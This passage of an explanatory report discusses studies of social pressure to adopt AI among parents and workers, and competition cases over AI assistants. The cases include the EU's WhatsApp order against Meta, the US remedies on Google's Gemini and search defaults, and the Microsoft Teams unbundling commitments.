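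Each parent named a price for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Average willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10 points of peer use, from about $17 in the 20% scenario to about $28 in the 80% scenario, an increase of more than 60%. Because answers were capped at $60, an average of $28 means fewer than half the parents would have paid the full price even in the 80% scenario. Peer pressure this strong may therefore increase use of the free versions of AI assistants more than it increases subscriptions.

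In the first experiment, all 993 American parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. A random half also read a warning about a study in which high school students with access to GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning without it. Before the warning, both groups on average thought AI improved students' reasoning. Afterwards, the warned parents on average expected it to do harm. Yet they would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription than the unwarned parents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

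The warning did make parents more likely to prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. Of those who had read it, 57% preferred this, compared with 44% of those who had not. In total, 458 of the 993 parents wanted AI kept from all students but let their own teenager use it.

The warning worked better in the second experiment, which left out the sentence about AI's benefits. It lowered parents' willingness to pay by $4.22, almost a fifth, and made them about a third less responsive to peer use. A stronger warning in a later experiment also reduced demand, although parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI. Information about risks can evidently reduce demand, but the fear of falling behind still increases it.

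Asking parents about four scenarios in a row may also have prompted them to raise their offer each time. To check this, the researchers gave 186 other parents one scenario each. On average, parents offered $17.98 in the 20% scenario and $26.02 in the 80% scenario. This 45% increase is smaller than the original one but still large.

### Pressure or a sign of quality

Parents might offer more for a popular product simply because they take its popularity as a sign that it works. If so, hearing that more teenagers use AI should improve parents' opinion of it and make them less supportive of a ban.

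Bursztyn and colleagues tested twice whether the share of teenagers using AI affects parents' views of it. They first asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was two percentage points higher in the 80% group, but with so few parents, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points lower to 16 points higher. They then told 674 American parents that, according to earlier survey answers, either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who heard the higher figure rated Claude Pro 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was three percentage points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

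The researchers conclude that these tests rule out learning about quality as the explanation. The tests make a large effect from such learning unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The second test raised parents' estimates of peer use by only 15 points, which was worth less than $3 in the main experiment. A ten-point scale might not detect a $3 improvement in perceived quality.

Parents' stated reasons give the pressure explanation more support. Most of the 200 parents thought a child without AI would be at a disadvantage, and most would not let their child use it if no classmates did. When the 458 parents who wanted a ban but allowed AI at home explained why in their own words, the most common reason was keeping up with others, which about 20% mentioned. That category also included a slightly different reason, that AI is now so common that teenagers should know how to use it. Only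 2% said the school required it, so these parents felt more pressure from other families than from teachers.

The findings may not extend far beyond schoolwork. Grades rank students against each other, so one student's improvement can hurt another's standing, but asking ChatGPT for a recipe doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage. The researchers recruited the parents through Prolific and excluded the half who misunderstood how the payment worked. They also asked only whether parents wanted a ban, not how much they would pay for one, so there is no figure for AI comparable to the $24 that TikTok users would pay.

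### How many employers require AI

Most surveys of workers suggest that few are required to use AI, so Landymore's argument that people use it because their bosses make them may not explain much reluctant use. In a poll for the broadcaster CNBC in August, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 6% of American workers were at companies that required AI and 5% at companies that prohibited it. Another 34% said it was optional, and 55% had no official policy. The share of workers who must use AI is also 6% in Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), and it is 4% in Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026).

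SurveyMonkey found that 29% of workers used AI at work every day and another 34% used it less often. Even if all workers at companies that require AI used it every day, and only because they had to, they would make up about a fifth of daily users and about a tenth of all users at work.

Business leaders report AI requirements much more often than employees do. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reports that 58% of 1,295 leaders said their companies required AI. More than half of those companies required it only for certain jobs, which explains part of the gap. The leaders may also not be typical, or they may think they have required AI use when their staff think they have only recommended it.

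Softer pressure is much more common. In Omni Calculator's survey of 918 American workers, 26% said leadership strongly encouraged AI without requiring it. On a separate question, 22% said their employer provided official tools they were expected to use. PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails* found that 68% of people who use AI for their jobs work somewhere that encourages it.

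### Whether orders lead to real use

A requirement to use AI can increase log-ins without changing how people work. According to *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of a Gallup poll, workers were most likely to use AI when it fitted the way they worked and their employers supported it. Support may encourage use, but employers may also support AI mainly where it is already useful. Comparing firms that drop a requirement with similar firms that keep it would help show the requirement's effect.

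Some workers respond to pressure by hiding whether they use AI. Omni Calculator found that 26% had avoided or refused AI for a task without telling their manager or team, and 10% had claimed to use AI for work they had done themselves. Macao News cites a survey by the company Howdy in which 16% sometimes pretended to use it. An employer that measures adoption by asking staff would therefore count some use that never happened, just as counting Copilot licences includes idle ones.

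People can avoid AI for one task and still use it for others. In Omni Calculator's survey, senior leaders were the heaviest users (49% used AI daily) and also the most likely to have secretly avoided it (40%). A requirement to use AI in every job will also apply to people who gain little from it. Gallup found that service and office support workers who used AI were more likely than others to report that it had little, no or a negative effect on their productivity.

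Few workers resent being expected to use AI. About six in ten of Omni Calculator's respondents were expected to use it. Of those, roughly half mostly felt curious, relieved or energized, three in ten were indifferent, and one in five felt anxious, resentful or exhausted. In the Howdy survey, 92% agreed with their leadership's approach to AI, though 22% felt pressure to use it where they were not comfortable doing so.

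Given a free choice, 22% of Omni Calculator's respondents would do their core work without AI even if it took longer, and 42% would use AI only for small tasks. Since 19% had not used AI at work in the past month, at least 3% had used it despite preferring to do their core work without it. That share could be as high as 22% if everyone with that preference had used AI.

Competition between colleagues is harder to measure than orders from managers. SurveyMonkey found that 10% of workers who never use AI felt that it made their jobs less secure, compared with 24% of those who use it once a month or less and 22% of daily users. If this competition resembled the pressure parents feel, the workers who never use AI should have been the most worried. Many of them may have jobs that AI barely affects, so this doesn't rule out pressure in offices where most people use it. But 27% of daily users felt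 that AI made their jobs more secure, far more than in any other group, which is at least consistent with a fear of being left behind.

### The price of being seen to use AI

Pressure can also discourage people from using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using AI. People first earned up to £1 for counting emojis in five pictures. Some could press a button to see the correct answer from Google's Gemini.

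The researchers then gave each of 491 British adults 40 pence to keep or spend on reducing the earnings of people who had counted every picture correctly. Each penny they spent cut the other person's £1 by five pence, which nobody else received.

| Pictures solved with Gemini's help | Average share of earnings destroyed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 36% |

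People destroyed about 10% even when the other person had no access to Gemini, so complete reliance on it raised the average by about 26 percentage points, to 36%. Punishing complete reliance cost the punisher only about seven pence on average. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less, so much of the 36% came from a minority who punished harshly.

Emoji counting probably encourages this reaction, because people are paid for their effort and pressing a button removes it. A colleague who uses AI to finish a shared report on time saves everyone work and might be thanked. Still, some hostility exists in real workplaces. SurveyMonkey found that 35% of workers would ban junior staff from using AI at all.

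Hiding AI use only partly protects people from being penalized for it. When participants had to rely on other people's own reports of how much help they had used, they destroyed 32% of the earnings of those who admitted relying on Gemini throughout. But they also destroyed slightly more from people who claimed not to have used it than from people they could verify had not.

Few of the non-users in Pew's survey named fear of judgement as a major reason for avoiding chatbots. In the experiment, people who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as the other person relied more on Gemini. If using AI makes people more tolerant of it, wider use would reduce the penalty for using AI and increase the pressure on people who don't use it.

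### Why more assistants would not remove the pressure

Suppose 80% of a class uses ChatGPT. If four new companies enter the market and those students split equally among the five assistants, each assistant has 16% of the class, but a student who wants to avoid AI still competes with the same 80%. Rivalry between the companies may even increase that student's disadvantage by making the assistants better and cheaper.

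The social media research points the same way. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people who used several platforms could be trapped as well as those who used one, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would necessarily help. They see more promise in limits on features that make abstaining costly and in agreements among groups to cut back together. (Some of them founded a company, Nomo, that organises such breaks.)

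A better-designed product can reduce parents' opposition without relieving the pressure to keep up. In another experiment with parents, 56% supported a ban on AI tools that solve maths problems, but only 39% supported one on a structured AI tutor. Willingness to pay still rose with peer use by similar amounts for both.

A school-wide rule against AI use could reduce demand quickly, because when a whole class stops using AI, each student has less reason to start again. An angry user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't reduce this pressure, since the people around them face as much AI use as before. If the parents' answers also apply when peer use falls, a drop from 80% to 20% would reduce what they would pay by about $11, or almost 40%, even if their opinion of AI stayed the same.

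## The European order to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp

A wider choice of assistants matters to people who would rather use another company's AI, but does little for those who feel pushed into using AI at all. From January 2026, Meta's own assistant was the only one available inside WhatsApp in most countries. In June the European Commission, the EU's main competition authority, ordered Meta to let rivals back in free of charge.

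### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals

ChatGPT and other assistants had reached WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that connects a company's software to the app. Companies mostly use it for customer service, such as sending order notifications. It also let people message ChatGPT as they would a friend, without installing another app or opening an account. More than 50 million people had done so by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025).

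On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API starting January 15, 2026. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity left. ChatGPT users could move their past WhatsApp conversations to ChatGPT's own app by linking WhatsApp to a ChatGPT account before the deadline.

GDN Online reports that several small companies complained to the Commission, including the French start-up Agentik and the maker of the assistant Poke. The Commission opened an investigation on December 4. On February 9, 2026, it sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal account of the suspected breach that the company can answer before any decision. Meta replied, and on March 4 it offered to readmit rivals for a fee. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta allows rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for a fee* that the offer was to last 12 months. In April the Commission objected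 that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Hancock (2026) reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta then offered one month of free access in May.

The Commission was not satisfied, and on June 9 it gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before October 15 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

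### How a fee can work like a ban

Meta's fee applied to each free-form reply that an assistant sent. It ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 depending on the country, according to El Output's *WhatsApp opens the door to rival AI chatbots in Europe*. For one user over a 30-day month, that comes to:

| Replies per day | At the lowest rate | At the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €2.94 | €7.94 |
| 10 | €14.70 | €39.69 |
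| 30 | €44.10 | €119.07 |

Few assistants earn that much from a user. OpenAI earns about a dollar a year in advertising per free ChatGPT user, which would have paid for about 17 replies at the lowest rate. A $20 monthly subscription would have covered about 11 replies a day at that rate and about four at the highest, with nothing left for computing.

The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors". *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) does not include the calculation behind this claim, but the arithmetic supports it for any assistant that people use often and for free. A company with a small number of wealthy customers might have been able to pay.

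### Dominance and abuse

The Commission brought the case under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. A company is dominant if it is strong enough to act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. Dominance is legal, but a dominant company may not use its strength to shut out competitors.

The Commission provisionally believes that Meta has dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. WhatsApp has very many users in Europe, and someone who leaves it loses touch with contacts who stay. The Commission thinks Meta abused this position to help its own product in the market for AI assistants.

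The alleged abuse is a refusal to supply. EU law generally allows even a dominant company to keep its facilities to itself unless rivals need them to compete. The law firm Steptoe explains that abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access it had granted, as Meta did. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies a related principle from a court ruling on platforms that a company builds for others to use, in that case Android Auto, Google's software for cars. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it useful.

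The Digital Markets Act also regulates Meta, but Steptoe argues that none of the duties on its fixed list fits this case well. For example, the Act requires WhatsApp to open up to rival messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service.

### Why the Commission acted before a final decision

Interim measures are orders that a competition authority imposes while its investigation is running. The Commission can impose them if the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Harm is irreparable if a later decision could not undo it, for example because a start-up had already closed.

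*WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that investigations of this kind take almost four years on average. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in 2010 and decided it in 2017, and Google's appeals lasted until 2024. ChatGPT did not exist four years before the WhatsApp order. Ribera argued that the market for assistants could "have tipped" before an ordinary investigation ended, giving one company a lead that rivals could no longer overcome.

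The WhatsApp order is only the second time the Commission has used this power under the current rules, after an order against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001, under earlier rules, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical data. A court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm irreparable. *A rare show of force*, by the law firm Houthoff, suggests that this defeat helped deter the Commission from trying again for almost two decades. The test is also hard to meet. Kirkwood cites a review done for the Commission in which several interviewees called the standard for harm excessively burdensome.

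Acting early is also risky, because if the Commission eventually decides in Meta's favour, Meta may have carried its rivals' messages free for three years. Ribera answered that the order requires nothing new, since Meta had offered the same terms voluntarily until January.

### Whether assistants need WhatsApp

Meta says that rivals do not need WhatsApp to reach people, who can get AI assistants from app stores, websites and other services. Kirkwood quotes a company statement saying the Commission "incorrectly assumes" that the API is a key distribution channel for chatbots.

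This argument is convincing for ChatGPT. The 50 million people who had used it on WhatsApp, including anyone who tried it once, equal about 6% of the 900 million who used ChatGPT every week by February 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act* reports that an average of about 185.6 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search features each month in the six months to September 2026. ChatGPT was unavailable on WhatsApp in most of the EU for more than half of that period.

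The argument is weaker for companies that few people have heard of. Luzia and Zapia, two of the companies that complained in Brazil, described themselves as part of a market for AI services focused on instant messaging. A person who would never search an app store for Luzia might try it in an app they already have open. Without WhatsApp, OpenAI might lose a small part of its audience while Luzia might lose most of its customers, so the Commission's case depends more on the start-ups than on the best-known assistant. The Commission also argues that early access to users matters especially while the market is forming, because large companies' positions are easier to challenge now than later.

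Meta's other main objection to the order, which it called "regulatory overreach", is that it lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). However, when Meta introduced the ban, the standard terms included free replies to users who had written first, and the order restores those terms. The objection may be stronger now, because Meta planned to start charging businesses for such replies on October 1, 2026. If it has done so in Europe, a hotel now pays to answer a guest's question, while OpenAI answers its users free.

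Meta also argued that chatbot traffic strained its systems, that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and that the fee had restored their access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. These findings are still provisional. A final decision against Meta would need fuller proof and might allow a charge closer to what the messages cost Meta to carry.

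### Italy and Brazil acted first

Two national authorities had already intervened by the time Meta's ban took effect. Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp. It extended the case to the new terms on November 25, 2025, and imposed interim measures in December. The Commission therefore left Italy out of its first objections but later took over the Italian investigation, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*.

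In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained on November 21, and the competition authority, CADE, suspended the new terms on January 12, three days before the ban was due to begin. CADE's tribunal upheld the suspension on March 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*.

| | First interim order | What happened over the fee |
|---|---|---|
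| Italy | December 2025 | Meta charged €0.0572 per reply from February 16 |
| Brazil | January 12, 2026 | CADE ruled that charging broke its order |
| European Commission | June 9, 2026 | The Commission ordered free access |

National authorities in Europe often face a lower legal threshold than the Commission does, which helps explain why Italy acted quickly. Meta responded to the Italian order by charging rival assistants for every reply, so few could afford to serve Italian users despite the order. According to its announcement, Brazil's CADE found that such charges could keep new companies out of the market or stop them growing, and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. The Commission reached the same view of the fee under a different law. The Brazilian fine is tiny for a company of Meta's size, whereas the Commission's penalties rise with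 turnover.

### What followed the June order

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on July 13, almost six months after it left. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that the service is available only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). People can send text, voice messages and images to a verified phone number without a ChatGPT account, though OpenAI limits how much each person can use it. Around the same time, OpenAI also brought ChatGPT to two other messaging apps, Viber and South Korea's Kakao.

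OpenAI does not appear to have published how many Europeans use ChatGPT on WhatsApp, and no comparable figures have emerged for smaller assistants, so the order's effect on competition is unknown.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Meanwhile, Meta may be opening another route for rival assistants itself. The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) describes a feature, spotted in a test version of WhatsApp in September, that would let users connect another company's AI agent and talk to it like any other contact. It is unclear whether Meta will release the feature widely, and on what terms.

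### What the order does for people who dislike Meta AI

The order helps people who dislike Meta AI but want an assistant inside WhatsApp, because they can now message ChatGPT there. It does very little for people who are happy to open a separate app, since they could already use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that way. It does nothing for people who want no AI in WhatsApp, because Meta can keep its own assistant in the app.

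Even among the first group, the number who switch may be small. Meta AI is still built into WhatsApp, while using a rival requires people to find its number and start a conversation. Very few Google users switched to Bing when asked directly which search engine they wanted, and the order doesn't require Meta to ask people which assistant they want. There may also be few devoted Meta AI users who could switch, because most people who use Meta AI already use another assistant for most of their tasks.

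The order could matter much more to the survival of small AI companies. If Meta cut off an assistant that depends on WhatsApp, the assistant could lose most of its users overnight, even if they were all satisfied with it. That commercial failure would not be caused by public dislike. Dislike of Meta AI was not part of the legal case either. Competing companies made the complaints, and the Commission had to show likely harm to competition, which it could have done even if Europeans loved Meta AI.

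Comparing countries with different rules could show how much access to WhatsApp matters. From July, ChatGPT was available on WhatsApp in Ireland but not in Britain. If its total use then grew faster in Ireland than in Britain, relative to earlier trends, WhatsApp was bringing in people the app and website had not reached. If there was no such difference, most people who messaged ChatGPT on WhatsApp would probably have used it anyway. The same comparison for Luzia or Poke would be a better test of the Commission's case, because those companies have fewer other ways to reach people.

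## Competition cases over Google's and Microsoft's AI products

Google and Microsoft control other routes by which AI reaches people, including Android phones, the Chrome browser, the leading search engine and Office. Competition authorities were investigating some of these before ChatGPT existed. They now also have to judge whether a company that dominates one of them will dominate AI. The most important ruling so far came in United States v. Google, which the Department of Justice and a group of states filed in October 2020.

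### The ruling on search defaults

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, and Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Mehta chose the remedies a year later, reports that half of all American searches went through defaults that Google had secured by contract. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, which also use Google by default. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

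Google violated competition law through its exclusive terms. It paid the best rates to companies that made Google the default everywhere on a device, and it required phone makers that wanted its app store to take its search app and Chrome as well. Rivals therefore received few searches and had little data to improve with, which gave phone makers even less reason to choose them.

### How AI assistants changed the remedy

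Mehta's 2024 ruling mentioned ChatGPT twice, and his 2025 opinion mentioned it 28 times (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). The rise of AI assistants gave him reason both to extend the remedies to Gemini and to spare Google the harshest ones.

In a May 2025 filing, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that without its proposed remedies, Google would use its advantage in search to stifle competition in generative AI. Google (2025) called the proposed AI restrictions "vastly overbroad". Mehta agreed with the enforcers in principle that the remedies should cover AI, because assistants and search engines both answer questions on almost any subject. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using AI instead.

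The enforcers also wanted Google to sell Chrome and to stop paying for defaults. Mehta refused to order the sale, mainly because Google owed much of its success to a better product and because separating Chrome from Google's systems would be risky. The proposed ban on payments was a closer call. Mehta accepted that it could open the market, but thought phone makers would have to either keep Google as the default for nothing, saving Google tens of billions of dollars, or take less money from a search engine their customers liked less. Mozilla feared that losing the income could put Firefox out of business. The estimate by Allcott and colleagues that users would lose heavily if Bing became the default in every desktop browser also counted against the ban.

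Those objections would have applied even without AI. But Mehta added that letting Google keep paying was "more palatable" than it had been at the first trial, because AI companies now had the money and technology to compete with Google for default placement. If competition does not recover, he is prepared to reconsider banning the payments.

### What the order says about Gemini

US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated December 5, was to take effect after 60 days and last six years. It covers devices sold in the United States, except those that run Google's ChromeOS, and places four main limits on contracts for Gemini:

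- Google may not make its app store, or any other Google app, conditional on a phone maker taking Gemini.
- It may not pay a company, or license software to it, on condition that the company keeps rival AI products off its devices.
- Payment for placing Gemini in one spot on one device may not depend on any other placement or any other device.
- Contracts that pay for placing Gemini must end within a year.

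Google had asked for looser rules for Gemini than for search. Its proposal would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker that did not also take Gemini, Mehta explained in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Google argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. Mehta answered that nobody had presented evidence of this, and that the remedies were not meant to keep Google level with its competitors.

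The order still lets Google pay for default placement. The payments may not depend on exclusivity, and the agreements may last no more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

Google agreed to pay Samsung from January 2025 for phones and tablets that came with Gemini installed and opened it when the user held down the side key or said "Hey Google". Samsung could also install other assistants, and could leave the agreement each year. The contract was to run until the end of 2027, which is longer than the final judgment allows for American devices. Google can still pay for Gemini to open from the side key on those devices, but it needs a new agreement every year.

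The order makes it less expensive for a phone maker to try a rival assistant. For example, a hypothetical company sells ten million phones, and Google pays it $3 a phone to put Gemini on the side key. A rival offers $1 a phone for one million of them. If Google paid only when Gemini was on every phone, accepting the rival's offer would lose the company $30 million and bring in $1 million, a net loss of $29 million. Under the order, the company would lose Google's $3 on only those million phones, for a net loss of $2 million. It would still keep Gemini on all ten million unless it thought the rival would help sell phones.

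Critics of the remedies focus on this gap. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, argues that the market will stay closed because Google can keep paying to be the default for both search and AI. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* calls the continued payments the most consequential part of the decision. Mehta conceded much of this, writing that phone makers and browsers were still likely to choose Google for search. It is less certain that they would choose Gemini, since Google had no comparable lead in AI assistants.

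### The data Google must share

Search data matters to AI assistants because a language model on its own can draw only on its training data. To answer a question about this morning's news, an assistant looks up web pages and bases its answer on them, a technique called grounding. OpenAI once asked Google for a partnership in which Google would supply search results for this purpose, and Google declined. OpenAI began building its own index of the web after finding other suppliers' results poor.

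The final judgment gives such companies three kinds of help:

- **Index data.** Google must provide a list of the web addresses in its search index, with the dates on which it first saw and last visited each page, a spam score and some other labels.
- **User data.** Google must share the records of searches and clicks that it uses to build two of its ranking systems, after privacy protections have been applied. It must do so at least twice, but does not have to reveal its algorithms.
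- **Search results.** For five years, a rival can buy Google's results to show its own users. In the first year these can cover at most 40% of the rival's American searches, and the limit then falls, so that rivals have to build their own technology.

Companies qualify if they plan to compete with Google in search or search advertising, meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. Mehta expected OpenAI to qualify easily. The right to buy search results may still be less useful to assistants than to search engines, because it covers only searches by human users, not "synthetic queries". Assistants often turn one question into several searches of their own, and if those count as synthetic, an assistant could not use Google's results for them.

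None of these provisions moves a user's own data. Someone who leaves Gemini gets no help from them in taking past conversations to Claude.

### The appeals

Both sides appealed. By July 2026 the enforcers were asking the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states said that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of past violations to buy "tomorrow's defaults" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, and argued in October that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

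The appeal was undecided in early December 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Department of Justice and Google had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9. The two sides have also been arguing in Mehta's court over how to carry out the remedies. Google complains that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

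If Google wins outright, the limits on Gemini contracts will probably end too, because they depend on the finding about search. If the enforcers win on payments, phone makers may lose some income and much of their reason to choose Google's products.

### Google's AI in Europe and Britain

European authorities have examined how Google's AI products work in more detail. The Digital Markets Act, the law behind Europe's browser choice screens, requires Google to let other companies use Android's functions as effectively as its own services do. On January 27, 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how this requirement applies to AI, focusing on the functions that Gemini uses. These could include responding to a spoken wake phrase or carrying out tasks in other apps. Without such functions, a rival assistant can be a poor replacement for the one built into the phone, even if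 it is excellent at answering questions.

On the same day the Commission opened a second set of proceedings, about Google's duty to share search data with competitors. The Commission had to decide, among other things, whether the makers of AI chatbots are entitled to the data. Mehta had already decided that question in their favour in the United States.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search on October 10, 2025. The status lets the authority set rules for how Google behaves, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. On October 22, the authority gave Google and Apple the same status for their mobile platforms.

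Publishers have a different complaint. Google's AI summaries draw on their articles but reduce clicks to other websites. On December 9, 2025, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI search features without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Google's search results. Mehta had declined to order more choice for publishers because the American case concerned contracts for defaults, not how Google used websites' content.

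The opt-out for website owners addresses part of this complaint, but one website opting out may make little difference to the summaries. If ten sites explain how to descale a kettle and one withdraws, Google can summarise the other nine. The site that withdraws may gain no visitors, because searchers still find their answer at the top of the page. Withholding content has more effect when a newspaper has an exclusive story or many publishers act together. Even then, it would make the summaries worse or rarer, and searchers who dislike them still could not turn them off.

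### Teams and the price of a bundle

The closest completed precedent for a competition case about Copilot concerns Teams, Microsoft's app for chat and video meetings. Microsoft had included Teams in its Office subscriptions for businesses. Slack, a rival, complained to the European Commission in July 2020, and the Commission opened a formal investigation three years later.

Microsoft responded in October 2023 by selling European businesses its main subscriptions without Teams for €2 less per user per month. The Commission considered this insufficient. On September 12, 2025, it accepted binding commitments under which Microsoft must offer subscriptions without Teams for €1 to €8 less per month, depending on the plan. Microsoft must also let rival products work with Office and let customers take their Teams data elsewhere.

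Whether the separation helps rivals depends on the size of the discount. Suppose a rival meeting app costs €7 per user per month. A company that replaces Teams with it pays €5 more per user if the discount is €2, but saves €1 if the discount is €8. The rival therefore has to be much better than Teams to justify switching at the smaller discount, but only as good at the larger one.

Researchers could judge whether rivals gained by finding out how many customers chose a subscription without Teams, and how many of those then paid for Slack or Zoom. Lower prices alone do not show that rivals gained, because a customer can take the discount and then buy Teams separately. Because the discount differs between plans, researchers could also check whether rivals gained more among customers who were offered a larger one, after allowing for differences in the customers' size and needs.

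Businesses get the basic version of Copilot at no extra charge, so a company that buys ChatGPT instead saves nothing on its Microsoft bill. A remedy like the one for Teams would make Microsoft offer a cheaper version without Copilot. Home subscribers in Australia already had that option, the "Classic" plan, and the consumer-law case there is about whether Microsoft hid it.

### Whether control of older products passes into AI

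Enforcers fear that companies will use phones, browsers and office software to dominate AI, as Google used defaults to protect its position in search. Opponents reply that AI has already made the market competitive. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* makes this argument about the American case.

Google's own estimates favoured the opponents in early 2025. The District Court cites these figures for daily queries in late March of that year:

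| Assistant | Queries per day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | more than 200 million |
| Gemini app | about 140 million |
| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

Google had launched its first chatbot two years earlier and controlled both Android and the most popular browser, yet ChatGPT received more than eight times as many queries as the Gemini app. ChatGPT got some distribution help when Apple began building it into Apple devices in December 2024, but it had more than 100 million daily users by the end of that month, too many for a new partnership to explain.

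Gemini's later growth is better evidence for the enforcers. Gemini's share of visits to AI websites roughly tripled in the year to May 2026. Google had loosened its Android contracts before this growth began, so Gemini did not need exclusive terms to grow. It may still have needed paid placement, although improvements to the product could also explain the growth.

Google's control has carried over into AI within search, where most American adults now read AI summaries. Google told the court that American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced the summaries.

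Whether Microsoft controls the market for AI in office software depends on whether control means sales or user preference. Microsoft has sold millions of Copilot seats, but few people make Copilot their main tool. An enforcer worried about rivals' revenue therefore has more evidence than one worried about what people choose.

Companies can enter this market quickly, but winning a large share of it is harder. DeepSeek gained tens of millions of downloads within about a month. By June 2026, 90% of the users Zou surveyed mainly used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Of those three, only Gemini comes from a company that also controls a phone operating system or a major browser.

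Mehta's confidence in the new companies also rested on their access to capital, which they could lose. Google can pay for placement on a phone's side key out of its profits. OpenAI is still losing money and can outbid Google only while investors are willing to cover the cost. If investors stopped funding these companies, the argument for letting Google keep paying for placement would be much weaker, however good the rival assistants were.

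### What each remedy could change

| What the remedy changes | Examples | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The WhatsApp order; the EU proceedings on Android functions | People use a rival through the new route who did not use it before |
| Defaults | One-year, device-by-device contracts for Gemini | Phone makers choose different assistants, and buyers keep them |
| Price | Cheaper Office subscriptions without Teams | Customers take the discount and pay for a rival product |
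| Data | Google's index, click data and search results for rivals | Rivals' answers improve when people compare them without seeing the brands |

Giving rival assistants access to phone functions is the most direct help for people who are unhappy with their assistant and know what they would rather use. An Android owner who prefers Claude can install it today, but may keep using Gemini because only Gemini can do certain things on the phone. If Claude could do them too, the owner would no longer have that reason to stay with Gemini.

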